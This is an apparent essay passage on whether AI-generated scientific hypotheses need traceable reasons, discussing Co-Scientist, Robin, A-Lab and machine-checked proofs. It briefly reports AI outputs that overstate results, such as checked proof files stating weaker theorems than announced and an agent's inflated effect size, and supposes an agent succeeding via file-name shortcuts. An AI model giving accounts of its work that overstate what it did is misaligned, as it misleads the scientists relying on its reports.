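*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) extends this view to generative models, arguing that they can be part of a reliable workflow even though they hallucinate. But it rejects the sharp line between discovery and justification. If a true belief becomes knowledge because a reliable process produced it, then the process matters. A defender of opaque models can still use Popper's argument when someone will test the hypothesis and reliabilism when no one will, but reliabilism needs evidence about the process.

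### Co-Scientist

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) is among the best evidence for the objection. It describes a group of agents that all run on the Gemini model. A generation agent proposes hypotheses from the literature, and a proximity agent groups similar ones to keep the search broad. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. A ranking agent then runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates. An evolution agent combines and refines the top-ranked hypotheses, and a meta-review agent draws on the debates to write a research proposal. A supervisor agent plans the work and can run several lines of enquiry at once.

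The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard version, the chance that hypothesis i beats hypothesis j depends on the difference between their ratings R:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

After each match between two hypotheses, the winner gains points and the loser loses some, with a larger change if the result was unexpected. A hypothesis with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of the time. Google DeepMind says most of the system's computation goes into verifying hypotheses, including checks against the literature and databases of molecules and proteins.

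Besides the leukaemia drugs, the system proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)*, experiments on human liver organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues, confirmed activity against fibrosis. Some of the leukaemia candidates selectively killed cancer cells at doses realistic for patients. Researchers could run these experiments without knowing how Gemini came up with the ideas.

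A scientist who uses Co-Scientist gets a proposal with arguments she can check. The reviews and debates can show her which objections were raised against a hypothesis, but they take place after the generation agent has produced it and can't show why the agent did so. A high rating means only that the hypothesis did well in comparisons made by models.

### Robin

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about its system's reasons. Given the name of a disease, dry macular degeneration, the system reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause it. Its top-ranked mechanism involved the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that swallows debris from the eye's light-sensitive cells. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make the epithelium swallow more debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 drugs and wrote a report on each,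 giving the reasons for trying it and its possible drawbacks.

A language model compared 300 of the 435 possible pairs of reports on their scientific rationale, their pharmacology and the quality of the supporting studies. The team then tested five of the top candidates. One of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased the cells' uptake. Robin used the results to propose more drugs. Ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, did best of the ten the team tested.

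Ghareeb and colleagues could trace Robin's first success, the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632, to a single paper in its literature search. In that paper, the drug increased phagocytosis in human retinal cells that had been slow at it. This is much more traceability than a directly prompted model offers, but it doesn't establish that Robin would have missed the drug without the paper. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration, so the language model might have learned about them in training. Robin's process was also easy to follow. It called its tools in almost the same order every time, so the team replaced the agent with a notebook that runs the steps in a fixed sequence.

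The *Nature* version of *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026) reports tests in primary human retinal cells and a less familiar proposal to increase uptake by changing the cells' daily rhythm with KL001, an experimental drug that nobody had proposed for macular degeneration.

Some readers of the preprint called the ripasudil idea obvious in retrospect. Andrew White, one of Robin's developers, replied in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that people could debate how obvious it was, but that what matters is whether it helps patients. This is close to the argument from Popper, and for a patient it is surely correct.

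### The test needs a record too

Robin's data-analysis agent found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold. A human scientist who analysed the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Both results favour the drug, but the effect looks modest in the human's analysis.

According to the preprint, the two analyses were similar, except that the human also removed a small background signal. That is unlikely to explain the gap, because subtracting the same background from the treated and untreated cells would make the ratio larger, and the human's ratio was the smaller one. Someone would have to compare the agent's notebook with the human's steps to find out what happened. Step 2 of the argument relies on the test result needing no explanation, but here the size of the result depended on an analysis that itself needed tracing.

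The preprint's abstract makes a different kind of error when it presents an RNA experiment as explaining how ripasudil increases uptake, and reports that the gene ABCA1 became more active. The results section shows that the cells in that experiment had received Y-27632. The experiment therefore did not test ripasudil, though ripasudil may well have the same effect, since both drugs block ROCK. A reader can catch this error only by tracing the claim back to the experiment.

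Ding and colleagues give an example from materials science. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned whether it had correctly identified what it had made, and its success depended on how reliable those identifications were.

### Twenty tests

Most hypotheses never reach a laboratory, so scientists have to decide which ones deserve work before they know which are true. The philosopher Larry Laudan called this the context of pursuit, which the distinction between discovery and justification leaves out.

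Suppose a laboratory can run 20 tests, and 2% of a model's hypotheses would succeed. If the scientists choose at random, they should expect 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 successes, with a 33% chance of at least one. If they can use the model's reasons to pick out a group in which 6% would succeed, they should expect 1.2 successes, with a 71% chance of at least one. Without the reasons, they would need 60 tests to expect 1.2 successes.

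A threefold improvement may be optimistic. When Xiong and colleagues selected answers with well-supported rationales, the odds of being right were about 1.7 times as high as for all answers. The same factor would raise 2% to 3.4%, so 20 tests would yield about 0.7 successes. That would still be useful, but nobody has shown that the gain carries over from questions with a few possible answers to open-ended hypotheses.

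A defender of opaque models could reasonably argue that an unexplained score is just as useful if it picks drugs that work. On average, 7.25 of the top ten hypotheses chosen by Robin's ranking model were also in the human experts' top ten. When given the same comparison again, the model made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. However, some agreement was to be expected because the developers had built the model's instructions from experts' judgements, and agreement with experts doesn't show that the model picks drugs that work. To measure that, the team would have to test some low-ranked drugs as well.

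The reasons behind a hypothesis matter more when testing it is slow, expensive or risky. King contrasts two robotic systems he helped create. Adam worked with explicit hypotheses about yeast genes and chose experiments to decide between them. Eve, which looked for drugs, put more emphasis on searching many compounds efficiently. When a robot can screen thousands of compounds, the scientist can accept a low hit rate and may not need an explanation. But a clinical trial can take years and expose patients to harm, and an ethics committee will want to know why anyone expects the treatment to work.

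### What to conclude from a failure or a success

Suppose a trial of fish oil for Raynaud's finds no benefit. The dose might have been too low to thin the blood, or thick blood might not cause the attacks. A team that knows fish oil was suggested because it thins the blood can measure viscosity during the trial and find out which explanation is right. If viscosity fell and the attacks continued, a higher dose is probably pointless. A team that knows only that a model suggested fish oil has much less idea what to try next.

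This requires a sound argument, but not a faithful one. Measuring viscosity would be just as informative if the model had reproduced Swanson's case from its training data. For this purpose, a scientist could even ignore the model's rationale and write her own.

Knowing how a drug is supposed to work also helps show where a successful result might not apply elsewhere. Robin's proposed experiment involved feeding the retinal cells fragments of light-sensitive cells, which they have to clear in a real eye, but the team used fluorescent beads because they were available. The cells also received ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, so the experiment can't show which drug is more potent. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a proper comparison needs more doses and longer exposure.

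Ripasudil has to last long enough in the eye to act. *Liposome Encapsulation Enhances Ripasudil Therapeutic Efficacy Against Proliferative Vitreoretinal Diseases* reports that the drug has limited stability there and small molecules soon leave the gel inside the eye. Enclosing the drug in tiny fatty capsules made it work better against scarring in animals. The study concerned other retinal diseases, but the same problem could affect a treatment for dry macular degeneration. Someone who knows that ripasudil must keep ROCK blocked in the retina would think to ask how long the drug stays there, whereas the number of beads in a dish would not reveal the problem.

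Testing a hypothesis cannot settle disputes over credit, such as those over the phage hypothesis and the CRISPR-like enzymes, because they are about where the idea came from.

### How good is the record?

Reliabilism requires a record of success, and these systems have only short ones. If three of five leukaemia drugs worked, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Experts had also chosen those drugs from a longer list, so the record reflects their judgement as well as the system's.

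It is also unclear which cases belong in the record. Success with leukaemia drugs might be evidence about other leukaemia drugs, about all cancer drugs, or about biology in general. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it is a practical problem for research agents. Lotz and Wenzel compare an agent with a laboratory analyser. A laboratory validates the analyser against reference standards and doesn't recheck it at every use, because its task stays the same, whereas a research agent gets a different task each time. They suggest validating the parts that have a fixed task, such as a database query or an image-analysis model. A person would still need to review which parts the agent chose and what inputs it gave them, and a record of the intermediate steps makes this quicker.

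An agent can also have a good track record for a reason that won't last. For example, the chemist's agent might have taken its answers from file names that had so far been right. In that case the chemist does need to know what the answers depended on, because she wants to predict the system's next answer instead of judging the last one.

Being able to test a hypothesis offers little reassurance if nobody does, and often there is no external test. Nine of the research systems that Ding and colleagues examined ran the whole research cycle on their own. Seven of these only reran experiments mechanically, and the eighth had a check that nobody outside the project had confirmed. The ninth had an external check, but that system was built before language-model agents existed. The sample is mostly computing research, and systems with a laboratory, such as Robin, are in a better position to test their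 hypotheses.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics comes closest to the situation the objection describes. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. A Hilbert space is a space with lengths and angles, possibly in infinitely many dimensions, and a bounded linear operator is a rule that moves its points without stretching lengths beyond a fixed factor.

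$$T(M) \subseteq M, \qquad M \neq \{0\}, \qquad M \neq H$$

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof, credited to its model Claude, that the answer is no for separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert spaces. The proof constructs an operator with no such subspace. It comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step against fixed logical rules.

*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that outside auditors rebuilt the proof in isolation and ran it through three separate checkers. The proof passed all three, with no unproved steps and only Lean's standard axioms. The auditors also unpacked every definition in the formal statement to make sure it was about Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class.

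A mathematician can now rely on this theorem without knowing how Claude thought of the operator. But the checkers still examined every reason given for it, although Popper's argument would have allowed them to set the reasons aside. A proof is the argument for its conclusion, so checking it fully settles whether the conclusion is supported, wherever the idea came from. An experiment checks only a consequence of a hypothesis. If the consequence doesn't appear, the hypothesis or an assumption behind the test is wrong. Even if it does appear, the hypothesis may still be wrong, because something else could have produced it.

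Even a perfect proof checker leaves some tracing to do, because it verifies only the statement in the file. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem the accompanying paper claimed. A prominent case is OpenAI's checked proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), that proof covers a weaker theorem than the company announced. Checkers also don't detect earlier work. Of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked, 14 were already in the literature.

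Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17.4 million lines of Lean and passed six checkers, yet nobody can explain why it works. It is the best example of knowledge from an opaque source. Mathematicians can safely build on the result, but they may be unable to reuse the proof's ideas on another problem until someone finds out what those ideas are.

### Would better models remove the need?

Rasheed and colleagues reject the objection that larger models will make separate provenance records unnecessary. They say it confuses the quality of an answer with the accuracy of its attribution. If a model draws a conclusion from dozens of papers, readers need to know which papers support which claim, even when every claim is correct.

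They also argue that using a larger model moves errors from planning to writing up the results instead of removing them. That claim rests partly on old models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. More recent studies better support the distinction between answers and attribution. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 at citing pages that support its claims, and agents that answered the single-cell questions accurately often ignored reversed data.

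Better models could still reduce how much people need to check. If a future system were right 99.9% of the time on a stable kind of question, a physician could reasonably treat it like a laboratory analyser and check its sources only occasionally.

The physician would still need a record of the sources, because the literature changes. Suppose a flawless model reviews the treatments for Raynaud's, and a year later a journal retracts one of the trials because its data were invented. The model made no mistake, but some of its conclusions may no longer hold. A record of which claims rest on which trials would let her find those conclusions quickly. Without it, she could ask a newer model to redo the review, which might take little effort. But if the new review recommended something different, she would not know whether the retraction was the reason.
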